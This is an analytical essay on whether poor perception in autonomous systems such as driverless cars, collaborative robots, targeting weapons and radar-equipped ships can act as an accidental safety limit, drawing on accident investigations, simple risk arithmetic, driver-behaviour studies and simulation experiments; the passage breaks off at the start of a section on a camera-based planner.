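# Perception limits as accidental safety constraints in autonomous systems

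## How autonomous systems see and decide, and what the claim says

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, drones and some air-defence weapons. Designers usually make these machines safer by restricting what they may do or by improving what they can detect, and the two efforts normally help each other. In some systems they may not, because part of the good safety record comes from the machine's inability to detect or recognise what would trigger a bad decision. In such a system, a better camera lets the machine detect the trigger but does not fix the faulty rule behind the decision.

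Whether this really occurs depends on how sensing and choosing fit together inside the machine.

### From sensor to action

When a driverless car is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h and a person is standing at the kerb ahead, the car first needs raw signals from its sensors. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses lidar (laser pulses that build a three-dimensional picture), cameras, and radar, which measures distance and speed and keeps working in rain and fog. The lidar outputs points, the cameras pixels and the radar echoes, none of which is labelled as a person.

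Perception is the combination of sensors and software that produces a description of the surroundings, such as an adult standing still 40 metres ahead, half a metre from the road. *Safer Than Perception*, by Fränzle and Hein, sorts errors in this description by type. The software may miss the person, detect something but label it a waste bin, or get the distance or speed wrong. In poor visibility, the paper reports, detection rates often drop below two thirds and label accuracy easily falls below 90%.

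Prediction then estimates what the person will do over the next few seconds, such as stay put, walk along the pavement or step out. The decision layer, which driving papers call the planner or the driving policy, picks a path and a speed, and control software converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. This is the classical design described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). The decision layer works only from perception's description, so if perception outputs a waste bin, the car plans a route past a waste bin.

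The decision layer can also fail when the description is correct. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) calculate accident risk for such a car. They treat the two failures separately and note that the driving policy could respond badly "even with perfect perception". In runs with a perfect policy and perception that overlooked one hazard in a thousand, the chance of a serious accident over 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1%. In runs with perfect perception and a small policy failure rate, it was 1.2%. These results show that a car with perfect perception can still crash, but they don't show which failure is more dangerous, because the perception input is a probability per hazard and the policy input is a rate over time.

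Engineers can look for such failures by giving the decision layer the true state of the scene, usually in simulation. Any failure in this perfect-perception test comes from the decision layer.

### Two kinds of limit

A drone that cannot recognise vehicles at night and a drone whose operators forbid it to attack at night have records that look the same, because neither attacks vehicles after dark. If both are fitted with thermal cameras, the second drone still will not attack at night, because the order stands. The first can begin to attack, using whatever targeting rules its software already contained, and its record of not attacking at night is no evidence of whether those rules are any good.

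The first drone had a perception limit, meaning that it did not act because it could not detect or recognise something it needed to. The second had a deliberate limit, a restriction that people chose and wrote down. Real systems have both kinds of limit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, listed the deliberate limits on a test car that Uber was running in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber set a top speed of 45 mph and ruled out highways and driving in heavy rain or snow, but it set no limit on driving in the dark. The software would not engage outside routes that Uber had mapped, while the human operator had to enforce the limits on conditions such as the weather.

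A perception limit disappears when the sensor is upgraded, whereas a deliberate limit stays in place unless somebody lifts it. There may also be no document recording that the perception limit existed.

### The claim, and the objection to it

The claim is that some autonomous systems stay safe partly because they cannot perceive well enough to act on an unsafe rule, and that better perception can make those systems more dangerous if nobody corrects the rule. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a fault dormant as long as it produces no error, and calls the input that triggers it the activation pattern. An autonomous system's decision layer gets its input from perception, so a dormant decision fault is an unsafe rule or learned habit that has never received its activation pattern from perception.

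Suppose a car has poor night vision. It registers an upright shape at the kerb but cannot tell whether it is a person or a post. When it cannot perceive well enough, its fallback is to creep past at 15 km/h. Its decision layer also contains a rule that a pedestrian facing away from the road will not cross, so the car may keep its speed. That rule has never run at night because the car cannot recognise pedestrians in the dark. Engineers then fit a better camera. The car now recognises a man with his back to the road and keeps going at 50 km/h, but he turns round and steps off the kerb. Excluding reaction time, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs a little over 1 metre to stop from 15 km/h and almost 14 metres from 50 km/h.

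The obvious objection is that poor perception injures and kills people, so better perception normally makes a system safer. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a file from the American road-safety regulator, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system in conditions such as glare. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed further crashes, in each of which the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The crashes also show that a fallback does little good when the system cannot detect that its view is impaired. In those that the regulator reviewed, the software either failed to detect the impairment or gave no alert until just before impact.

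So why would poor perception ever protect anyone? Fränzle and Hein give an example that makes the difference exact, although they wrote it for another purpose. A car comes up behind an obstacle and may swing into the oncoming lane to pass. The software permits the manoeuvre only if two conditions hold together:

- *necessary*: it has detected an obstacle in its own lane;
- *safe*: it has detected no pedestrian, car or motorcycle in the space it would use.

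If the car fails to detect the obstacle, it sets *necessary* to false and does not swing out, though it may well hit the obstacle. If it fails to detect an oncoming motorcycle, it sets *safe* to true and pulls out in front of the motorcycle. Poor perception can therefore protect people only where the dangerous action requires a detection and doing nothing until then is fairly harmless. A weapon that must recognise a target before it fires comes close to meeting both conditions, but a car already moving at 50 km/h mostly does not, unless it slows down when in doubt, like the invented car above.

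A risk model can easily rule out the exception by assumption. When Popov and colleagues combined both kinds of failure, they assumed that the policy fails at least as often after a late detection as after a prompt one. This is sensible for a car that has to brake for a hazard, but it means that earlier detection can never do harm in the model, so the results cannot count as evidence against the claim.

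### A three-part test and three grades

An incident supports the claim if three things are true of it:

1. The unsafe rule was already present before the change.
2. A perception limit kept the rule from acting, or kept the harm small.
3. A change in perception let it act.

The second part is usually the hardest to show. A system may have a clean record because of luck, an alert operator or a speed cap, so what it failed to see may explain only some of that record, or none of it. The third part applies only when the system's perception changes. It does not cover a car that moves to a busier district with the same cameras, even though that car may meet the trigger more often.

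In a *full case*, the evidence shows all three parts. In a *partial case*, it shows two and the third is inferred. The lowest grade, *decision fault only*, covers incidents where the system saw what was there and chose badly, but no upgrade had exposed the fault.

The Tempe test car shows why the grades are needed. On the night of 18 March 2018, it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, the car was about 74 metres (243 feet) away and could have stopped in a little over 40 metres with the braking its software allowed. It did not brake for her, largely because of written rules. Whenever the software reclassified her (as a vehicle, unknown object or bicycle), it discarded her earlier positions and often treated her as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal,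 such as reaching the other side, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. When it registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule delayed braking for a full second.

The car detected a person and still ran her over, but the case fails the second and third parts of the test, because no perception limit had been keeping those rules from taking effect and no new sensor triggered them. It belongs in the lowest grade, and it fits imperfectly even there because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's account suggests that if the software had done so steadily, it might have predicted from her movement that she would cross. Better perception might therefore have saved her, even though the car did detect her. The one-second delay was also partly a perception problem, since Uber had added it out of concern that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently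 without need. The NTSB named the operator, who was looking at her phone, in its official probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

Other well-known incidents are easy to over-read in the same way, including the recall of driverless taxis over their behavior around stopped school buses. The different grades also call for different remedies. A decision fault on its own is a reason to test the decision layer more thoroughly, whatever sensors the system has. Only a full or partial case is a reason to treat a sensor upgrade as a hazard in itself, which the safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) would have to address.

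### Systems with no clean boundary

Many newer systems combine seeing and deciding, which the discussion so far has treated as separate. An end-to-end system is a neural network that takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such networks, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that developers train the whole network together, so each correction to the driving passes back through every layer, including those that process the raw input.

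This makes each part of the test harder to apply. There is no line of code to point to as the rule that was already present. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes large learned models as in effect a black box to the engineers who build them, and adds that a slight change in the input can shift the output a great deal. A new camera might therefore cause bad driving even if there was no dormant fault. If the developer retrains the network to suit the camera, both perception and decision-making change, so nobody can tell which change caused the resulting behavior.

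Researchers have tried to infer the boundary between perception and planning from behaviour. *VLAN* (2026), a navigation benchmark for models that handle both images and text, records whether a model names the obstacle correctly and whether the movement it predicts succeeds. If the model names the obstacle correctly but the movement fails, the benchmark counts a planning failure. This is useful, but a model's words are only indirect evidence of what guided its movement.

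In *DrivingBench* (2026), several models drove a real Toyota along a course marked with cones. Ten of eleven attempts ended with a human operator braking. The paper classes the most common problem, misreading which side of the lane a row of cones marked, as a perception failure. Yet one model explained afterwards that the decisive error was "assuming that cone color identified boundary side". It had apparently seen the cones and their colours well enough but applied a false rule about them, which looks more like a decision fault. The paper concedes that a single failure can have several causes.

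The boundary is also a matter of degree. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, says that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded and that many such systems keep a good deal of internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts learn together but which still outputs explicit objects and road features that engineers can check. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the two companies' systems are more alike than their public argument suggests. Waymo also runs a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents this as the answer to "black box failures" in pure end-to-end designs. Waymo has a commercial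 interest in the rival design, so its judgment needs some discounting. The list of objects still helps investigators, but it is incomplete because Waymo's components also pass each other learned numerical codes that no person can read directly.

With a pure end-to-end system, an investigator who still has the old network can show that network clear daylight scenes containing the suspected trigger and record how it drives. If it drives badly there too, the unsafe habit was present before the upgrade. Without the old network, the investigator can only infer whether the incident meets the first part of the test, so the incident can be a partial case at most.

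## Calculations and human studies showing how better sensing can raise risk

Simple arithmetic can show when a better sensor could make a machine more dangerous, even without an incident to examine. The inputs here are invented round numbers, so the size of each result means little, but the direction of the change and the point at which it reverses matter.

### When the fallback is safer than the rule

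Take again the car that sees badly at night and creeps past anything it cannot identify. Let *u* be the share of encounters in which it cannot see well enough and falls back. Let *f* be the chance of an injury when it falls back, and *q* the chance of an injury when its decision rule handles the encounter instead. The average risk per encounter, *R*, is then

R = u·f + (1 − u)·q

Suppose f is 1 in a million and q is 1 in 10,000. With the old camera, the car falls back in 90% of encounters (u = 90%), and R is 10.9 in a million. A new camera cuts u to 10%, and R rises to 90.1 in a million, about eight times as much. R rises because the car relies on the rule nine times as often, even though neither the rule nor the fallback has got worse.

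Rearranging the formula gives R = q − u·(q − f). The perception limit therefore protects people when f is smaller than q, because every extra fallback lowers the average, and harms them when f is larger. If crawling along in the dark leads to an injury in 1 out of 1,000 encounters, because other drivers rear-end the car, the same new camera cuts R from 910 to 190 in a million.

The formula leaves out cases where the car doesn't detect that its view is impaired and so never falls back, as happened in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed. If, with the original f and q, the old camera also misses a person without triggering the fallback in 1% of encounters, and one such miss in a hundred ends in an injury, these misses add 100 in a million to the risk. If the new camera cuts them to 0.1% of encounters, total risk falls slightly, from about 110 to about 100 in a million, even though the rule's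 share of it has grown tenfold.

A developer who looked only at that total would call the upgrade a success and leave the rule unchanged. Cutting q to 12 in a million at the same time would have reduced the total to about 21.

### A car that overlooks almost nothing

The model by Popov and colleagues covers the far end of this scale, where the car detects nearly every hazard. It represents a drive as a series of moves among eight states, defined by three distinctions: whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether its speed is above or below 15 metres per second (m/s), and whether it is braking for a hazard. The rates of movement between states come from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. In a braking state, the car may detect the hazard immediately or after a short delay. An accident ends the run and counts as serious above 15 m/s and minor below.

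In the runs with a perfect policy, a car that overlooked one hazard in a thousand had a 0.12% chance of a minor accident over 9,100 hours, close to its chance of a serious one. When the car overlooked one hazard in ten thousand, both chances were about a tenth as large. Misses during fast driving between intersections contributed most to serious accidents, so Popov and colleagues recommend that developers improve perception there first.

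In the runs with perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance of a minor accident was just over 2%. Popov and colleagues describe the gap between the two groups of runs as two orders of magnitude, but their figures for serious accidents, 0.1% and 1.2%, differ by a factor of about 12. They acknowledge that the two inputs differ in kind but still consider the comparison "indicative".

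The low figure for perception is probably less indicative than the paper suggests. While cruising fast between intersections, the modelled car encounters a new hazard about 170 times an hour. If it spent only a tenth of its 9,100 hours that way, it would encounter some 155,000 hazards and overlook about 155 of them. A 0.1% chance of a serious accident would then mean that fewer than one in 100,000 overlooked hazards led to one. The low figure therefore depends heavily on how harmless overlooked hazards are in the model, and the paper concedes that some of the accident rates involved might be impossible to measure accurately.

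The runs that combined both kinds of failure are more useful. Popov and colleagues varied how often the policy failed after a late detection by a factor of a hundred, and the results hardly changed. The outcome depended mainly on how often the policy failed after a prompt detection. When a car misses so few hazards, most of the remaining risk comes from hazards that it detects in time but handles badly, and an even better sensor would not remove that risk.

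The model takes its speeds from the recordings of human driving and keeps them the same however good the perception is, so it cannot show whether a car would drive faster if it could detect things further away.

### Speed, distance and area

A cautious car drives no faster than lets it stop within the distance it can see. If *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* its braking deceleration and *d* the distance at which it can detect an obstacle, the highest permitted speed satisfies

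v·t + v²/(2a) = d

A car that must be able to stop within the distance it can see, d, has a maximum speed v given by d = v·t + v²/(2a), where t is its reaction time and a is its braking deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it then needs to stop. Solving for speed gives v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad). With t = 0.5 seconds and a = 6 metres per second squared, a car that can see 25 metres may drive at up to 14.6 m/s, or 52 km/h. If a better sensor extends d to 100 metres, the maximum speed rises to 31.8 m/s, or 114 km/h. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, so it is about 4.7 times as great at the higher speed.

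At either speed, the car can stop for a stationary obstacle that it detects at full range, but not always for something that appears closer. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead, the slower car brakes to 28 km/h before it hits the child, while the faster one is still travelling at about 112 km/h. The speed rule never allowed for people who enter the road inside the sight distance, but this omission did less harm when the car could see only 25 metres. A written cap of 50 km/h would have kept the speed down after the upgrade, and the car would have used its longer view only to brake earlier.

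Factory robots that work near people without a fence follow a comparable rule. The robot must keep a minimum distance from the nearest person and stop if that person comes closer. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for such robots, sets out how to calculate the distance, and the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2:2025 took the method over. The distance *S* is a sum of six parts:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

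- *S_h* is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. At 1.6 m/s for 0.3 seconds, this is 0.48 m.
- *S_r* is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake. At 1 m/s for 0.1 seconds, this is 0.10 m.
- *S_s* is the robot's braking distance, here 0.10 m.
- *C* allows for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensor detects it, here 0.20 m.
- *Z_d* is the uncertainty in the sensor's measurement of where the person is, here 0.50 m.
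- *Z_r* is the uncertainty in the robot's own position, here 0.01 m.

The total is 1.39 m. If a better sensor cuts Z_d to 0.10 m, the total falls to 0.99 m, and the robot may keep working with a person 40 cm closer.

The specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s when the person's speed is not measured. A worker who hurries at 2.5 m/s covers 0.75 m in the same 0.3 seconds, which is 0.27 m more than S_h allows. With the old sensor, the measurement error was rarely at its worst, so much of the 0.50 m allowance for it was usually spare and could absorb the difference, although nobody intended it for that purpose. The new sensor leaves at most 0.10 m spare, so at least 0.17 m comes out of the allowance for an outstretched arm. In this case the upgrade may also provide a solution, because a sensor that locates people more precisely can often measure their speed too, and the robot can then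 use the measured speed.

For a weapon that searches for targets, the gain goes into area. If *A* is the area it searches, *ρ* the density of objects that are not targets and *e* the chance that it mistakes any one of them for a target, the expected number of false engagements, *N*, is

N = A·ρ·e

With an area of 10 km², 2 such objects per km² and an error of 5% per object, N is 1. Suppose a better sensor cuts the error to 2% but also lets the weapon search 50 km². N rises to 2, so the weapon makes twice as many mistakes per search even though it judges each object more accurately. Keeping N at 1 would have required a fivefold cut in the error, to 1%, to match the fivefold increase in area. If the operators had kept the weapon to the original 10 km², N would have fallen to 0.4.

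For a weapon with a single warhead, which can attack only once, the chance of at least one mistake is the more useful figure. Assuming the weapon checks every object and its errors are independent, that chance rises from 64% to 87%. Both figures would be lower if the weapon found a real target first. Errors may also cluster, for instance if the software mistakes every tractor of one type for a missile launcher.

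### Drivers who can see further

The car, the robot and the weapon become more dangerous only if somebody uses the better sensor to drive faster, work closer or search more ground. Road researchers have tested whether human drivers behave this way.

Kallberg (1993), in *Reflector Posts*, reported a field experiment on two-lane rural roads in Finland. Reflector posts stand along the roadside and show drivers at night where the road goes. The researchers formed 20 pairs of road sections and randomly chose one from each. In autumn 1987 they put up posts every 60 metres along the chosen sections, 548 km in all, and left the others as controls. They then compared police accident records from the five years before with those from the two years after.

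On narrower, more winding roads with an 80 km/h limit, drivers went faster in the dark after the posts were installed. The largest increases were 5 to 10 km/h, and injury accidents in the dark rose by 40 to 60%. On better-built roads with a 100 km/h limit, Kallberg found only small effects on driving and accidents.

Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Three of the control roads had exceptionally many accidents before the trial. Such high counts tend to fall on their own, which makes the roads with posts look worse by comparison. The estimated increase in injury accidents on the 80 km/h roads, day and night combined, was about 43%, but it would have been roughly half that if those three control roads had been near the average.

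Most other ways of helping drivers see at night have made roads safer. This is expected, since injury accidents are about one and a half times as likely in the dark as in daylight. Wanvik (2009), in *Effects of road lighting*, analysed 763,000 injury accidents on Dutch roads over twenty years and found that lighting halved the number in darkness, with a slightly larger effect on fatal accidents. If drivers sped up under the lights, this offset only part of the benefit.

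Results from America are closer to the Finnish trial because they also concern guidance along rural two-lane roads. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) evaluated 228 curves in Connecticut and Washington State where engineers had added or improved chevrons, arrows and advance warning signs. Crashes in the dark fell by 27.5%, and crashes causing injury or death fell by 18%. The analysis corrected for the tendency of accident-prone sites to improve on their own. *Use of Reflectorization to Reduce Truck-Trailer Accidents* compared 2,060 trailers that had reflective markings with the same number of matched trailers that did not. The marked trailers had 15.1% fewer accidents of the kind that better visibility could prevent.

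One explanation would fit all of these results, although none of the studies tested it. Reflector posts show where the road goes, which makes faster driving feel safe, but they don't help the driver detect an elk or a pedestrian on it. Street lighting reveals both the road and the obstacle. Chevrons and warning signs mark the curve as a danger, and reflective tape shows the driver only the trailer. If this is right, an upgrade is risky when it improves sensing unevenly, enough to justify a higher speed but not enough to detect everything that matters at that speed.

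A night-vision display helps drivers see the road and obstacles on it. Stanton and Pinto (2000), in *Behavioural Compensation by Drivers of a Simulator*, tested one on eleven students in a driving simulator. The display laid an infrared picture over the driver's view of the road. Without it, drivers could see only 50 metres in fog. Each student drove for ten minutes in daylight, at night and in fog, and did the night and fog drives both with and without the display. They drove significantly faster with the display, and in fog they also overtook more.

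In the final run the display failed, and the researchers had the students switch it back on. The picture was as good as before, but the students now drove at about the speed they had chosen in fog without any display. This is the most telling part of the experiment because only the drivers' trust in the display had changed.

Every student in the study did each unaided run before the aided one, so practice could explain some of the extra speed. It would not explain why they slowed down at the end, though surprise or fatigue might. Stanton and Pinto conclude that the extra speed restored the old level of risk, but they measured speed and overtaking and had no accidents to count. They draw on risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they accept, but acknowledge that the theory is controversial. The extra speed could have offset only part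 of the aid's safety benefit.

Stanton and Pinto also describe a field study by Ward and Wilde at two railway crossings, one with a clear view of approaching trains and one with a blocked view. Drivers approached faster where the view was clear, and Ward and Wilde found no net gain in safety.

Both papers suggest that designers should decide in advance how much faster a vehicle may go with a better view. Stanton and Pinto propose a display that shows less of the road ahead when the driver exceeds a recommended speed, which deliberately restores a perception limit. Other designers have kept the display dark until the system detects a pedestrian or an animal. In a simulator, drivers' reaction times varied less with that version than with an always-on display.

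### Ships with radar in fog

Radar improved ships' officers' sight far more than any of these road measures improved drivers'. Before radar, an officer in thick fog could detect another ship only by its fog signal or when its bow came into view. *Collision at Sea despite Radar* explains that collisions continued because some crews failed to get the most out of the equipment, while others ran into problems of behaviour that radar had raised "in fog for the first time", since an officer who cannot detect the other ship has no decision to make about it.

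The international collision regulations require ships to travel at a safe speed, at which they can stop within a distance suited to the conditions, and radar can help justify a higher speed. CHIRP, a British confidential safety reporting scheme, published part of a fast-ferry operator's written procedure that applies this reasoning, in effect using radar range instead of eyesight in the sight-distance rule. The procedure allows the crew to consider radar and electronic charts when choosing a speed, but it also states that a reduction becomes more likely as visibility worsens.

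Several writers concluded that officers had taken the allowance too far, but their statistics are weak. According to *Human Factors and the Collision Problem* (1969), collisions per day of fog had risen about thirtyfold in the fifteen years since radar came into use. *The Statistics of Collisions at Sea* (1963), however, reports 1.2 collisions per fog day in north-west European waters in 1959, with no significant rise up to then.

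The thirtyfold increase is also hard to reconcile with the collision counts in *The Circumstances of Sea Collisions* (Cockcroft, 1982). Collisions reported to Lloyd's worldwide, excluding those in harbours and rivers, stayed between 57 and 94 a year from 1956 to 1980. Most of the collisions for which Cockcroft had details happened in poor visibility, so a thirtyfold rise in collisions in fog would have increased the total sharply.

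*The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea* (Phillips, 1975) reports 60 collisions in the English Channel area in the eight years to May 1963 and 94 in the next eight. Phillips thought radar was a likely cause of the increase and wrote, "We would do better to go back to fog horns alone." But these are raw counts, and without knowing how many ships passed through the Channel, we can't tell whether each passage became riskier.

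Radar may also have been a poor substitute for eyesight. In the Dover Strait, more than 80% of collisions over fourteen years happened in reduced visibility, and most of the ships involved carried radar. *Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Restricted Visibility* (Barratt, 1976) suggests that radar may be less effective than direct sight for resolving close encounters. On that reading, fog stayed dangerous because officers still perceived too little, not necessarily because they took extra risks. Cockcroft found that poor visibility multiplied the risk several hundredfold when ships met nearly head-on. He credited much of the later improvement off north-west Europe to traffic separation schemes, a deliberate limit that keeps ships going in opposite directions in separate lanes, whatever their radar shows.

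Individual collisions give better evidence of how officers behaved. Wylie, in *Collision at Sea in Fog*, examined 16 well-documented cases in which at least one ship was using radar. Nearly half the ships kept full or almost full speed until the collision or just before it, and he judged that each would have been very unlikely to do this without radar. Because he looked only at collisions, his sample leaves out fast ships that passed each other safely, so it shows that officers used radar to justify speed but not how much danger this added.

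Wylie also worked through an encounter that he modelled on two or three real collisions. Two ships detect each other in fog at 15.4 nautical miles. Ship B's officer wants to leave more room and turns 5 degrees to starboard. The radar still shows the other ship on nearly the same bearing, so he turns another 5 degrees, then 5 more, then 10. Each turn takes him further across the other ship's path. With 0.7 miles left he puts the helm hard over, and ship A rams him amidships. If he had held his original course and speed, the ships would have passed 1.6 miles apart.

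Without radar, ship B's officer would not have known about the other ship and would have had no reason to turn. His habit of making small turns did harm only because radar gave him something to react to, which makes this the closest human parallel to a dormant decision fault. But the example is constructed, and on other courses the lack of radar would have let the two ships collide.

Something similar happened in the English Channel on 28 May 2003, when the container ship *P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci* struck the yacht *Wahkuna* in thick fog. *Report on the investigation of the collision* (2003), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, found that each vessel had detected the other by radar at about 6 miles. The yacht's skipper misjudged the radar picture by eye and slowed down to let the ship pass ahead. The yacht would have crossed safely in front of the ship if he had kept going, but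 slowing down put the two on a collision course. The yacht sank, and its crew of five spent five and a half hours in a liferaft.

The container ship was doing 25 knots although the officers on the bridge could not see their own bow. It needed 2.4 nautical miles to stop from full sea speed with the engines full astern, and about 0.3 miles even from slow ahead, so on eyesight alone it could hardly have moved safely. The master relied on the radar plotter's prediction that the yacht would pass 0.2 miles away, although the performance standard for such equipment allowed an error of 0.7 miles in a crossing encounter. The MAIB also blamed the poor radar lookout kept on both vessels, and better use of the same radar would have prevented the collision. It thought the master was probably tired, as he had been on the bridge for 14 hours.

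According to the JTSB, Japan's transport accident investigator, more than half of the vessels that collided in fog had failed to keep a proper radar lookout. *MGN 369 (M+F)* (2024), official British guidance for ships in restricted visibility, says such collisions still happen and links them to officers who may not understand or follow the rules.

According to the *Wahkuna* file, French coastal radar tracked 19 other vessels through the area during four hours of very poor visibility that day, and only one of them slowed down because of it. Instructors on ship-handling courses had told MAIB that many officers trust radar too much. The investigators thought such officers would probably go faster in fog with radar than in clear weather without it.

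## Experiments that separate seeing from deciding

Nobody can rerun the *Wahkuna* collision with the same master and a weaker radar, but engineers can do something close to that with software. They can leave the decision layer as it is and change only its input, for example by giving it the true scene, as in the perfect-perception test. If they cannot take the system apart, they can still score what it noticed separately from what it did. Researchers have tried all of these methods on driving software and household robots, almost always in simulation.

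### When a better part makes the whole system worse

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked whether improving one machine-learning model can make the system around it worse. They treat the system as a chain in which an upstream model's output is a downstream model's input. A *self-defeating improvement* occurs when engineers replace the upstream model with one that does better on its own test, and the downstream model then does worse on its test even after retraining. Because it requires retraining, this definition excludes the simpler case in which engineers fit a new camera to a car without changing its driving rules.

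To find out where the loss comes from, Wu and colleagues compare the downstream model with the best possible one and split the difference into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

- *Upstream error* is the loss that would remain even if the downstream model made the best possible use of its input. It grows when the new upstream model throws away something the downstream model needs. A model may get better at telling cats from dogs by making all dogs look alike, which ruins its output for a second model that identifies breeds.
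- *Approximation error* arises when the downstream model is too simple to exploit its input. If it can only draw a straight line between two groups of points, more accurate points may leave it worse off, because the true groups lie on either side of a curve.
- *Estimation error* arises when a suitable downstream model exists but the training data are too few to find it. The paper illustrates this with a model that has only six training examples.

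A system with two upstream models can also lose accuracy when one of them improves, if their errors had been cancelling out. In a constructed example, a downstream model classifies every point correctly by relying on the upstream models' opposite mistakes. When one upstream model stops making mistakes, the downstream model can no longer separate the classes. This is the closest the theory comes to a dormant decision fault, where a missed detection offsets a bad rule.

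Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. The first model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. The system calculates depth as *z = C/d*, where *d* is disparity and *C* is a constant of the cameras. It converts the depths into a three-dimensional cloud of points, which separate detectors search for cars and for pedestrians.

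The first model was trained in two ways, once to minimise depth error and once to minimise disparity error. At depth *z*, a small disparity error *Δd* produces a depth error of about (*z*²/*C*)·*Δd*, where *C* is a constant, so training on depth penalises the same disparity error sixteen times as much at 40 metres as at 10 metres. The model trained on disparity had a lower average disparity error than the one trained on depth, 1.21 against 1.28. Its error was lower within 20 metres, at 1.21 against 1.32, but higher further away, at about 1.2 against 1.1.

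The researchers retrained two types of detector on the output of each model. The scores below are average precision for three-dimensional detection, which is measured out of 100. It rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it reports objects that aren't there.

| Target | Detector | Original depth model | Improved depth model | True depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | P-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
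| Cars | F-PTNET | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians | P-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians | F-PTNET | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Car detection got slightly worse, probably because most cars were far away, where the improved model was less accurate. The drop in pedestrian detection is more surprising, because the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved. One detector lost almost 7 points. The other held steady on this measure but lost about 2 points when the researchers scored it on a view from above.

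Wu and colleagues suspected the training data. The detectors had also been trained on distant pedestrians, whose point clouds were now noisier, and this seems to have distorted what they learned about how pedestrians look. Retraining on the same data had not helped, but when the researchers trained only on pedestrians within 20 metres, both detectors did better with the improved depth model than with the original. P-RCNN scored 34.20 compared with 30.53, and the other detector scored 46.14 compared with 44.10. However, P-RCNN's 34.20 is still no better than the 34.42 it scored before any of these changes.

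The experiment stops before any driving decision, and a detector that misses more pedestrians is a perception failure, so the result cannot reveal a dormant decision fault. It does show that a better component need not give a better system. The last column of the table is a reason not to overgeneralize, since true depth beat both estimated versions by a wide margin every time.

### A planner that receives the true scene

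In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) removed the detectors altogether. Their planner, also called PlanT 2.0, drives in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It receives from the simulator a simple map of the road and a list of the surrounding vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and obstacles with their true positions. It learned to drive by imitating a rule-based driver that can solve all the scenarios in the simulator's main test. Because the objects come as a list, the researchers could move or delete a single one and see how the planned path changed, which takes far more work with camera images.

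The planner normally steers around roadworks in the car's own lane. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. It also changed its path for roadworks beside the lane. When they left the warning sign in the lane but deleted the cones behind it, the planner did not react to the sign. It had apparently learned a fixed response to cones, wherever they stood, and nothing about obstacles in general. The researchers attribute this to the simulator's obstacles, which vary so little that the shortcut works in training.

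A second fault appeared when the car started closer to the roadworks. The planner changed lanes in time from a moderate distance, but from close up, where it should have steered more sharply, it planned much the same gentle curve and would have hit the obstacle. The rule-based driver had always changed lanes in the same way, so the planner had mostly memorised that path.

All of these failures belong to the decision layer, because the list gave the correct position of every object. They also suggest how a dormant decision fault might arise. If this planner were in a car whose camera often missed cones in the opposite lane, the car would usually drive straight past them, as it should, but a better camera would make it swerve. The poor camera would also miss cones in the car's own lane, where the swerve is needed, and the experiment included no camera that could show which effect is larger.

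The planner's predecessor could not have swerved for cones, because its input left out stationary objects. The researchers retrained the planner when they extended its input, so it learned the bad habit from the new information. The upgrade therefore only appears to have revealed a habit that the perception limit was suppressing.

Better perception went with higher benchmark scores. On 20 long routes that come with the simulator, PlanT 2.0 had a driving score of 28.6, while the best sensor-based system in the comparison had 4.94. On 220 short routes, PlanT 2.0 succeeded in 83.8%, against 69.1% for the best sensor-based system. These systems differ in more than their perception, so the gaps are only a rough guide to how much true input helps. The rule-based driver, which also works from the simulator's own data, scored 61.55 on the long routes, so PlanT 2.0 could have improved a lot by making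 better decisions. Its decisions also depended heavily on familiar streets. When the researchers removed the test town from the training data, its score fell to 13.4.

### Missing road edges and early starts

It is harder to tell which part failed when a planner works from camera images. In *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) diagnosed such a planner for a driving competition, where their team won one of the tracks. In each test, the planner controls the car for five seconds in a simulated reconstruction of a real drive. It scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than 4 metres to either side of the human driver's path.

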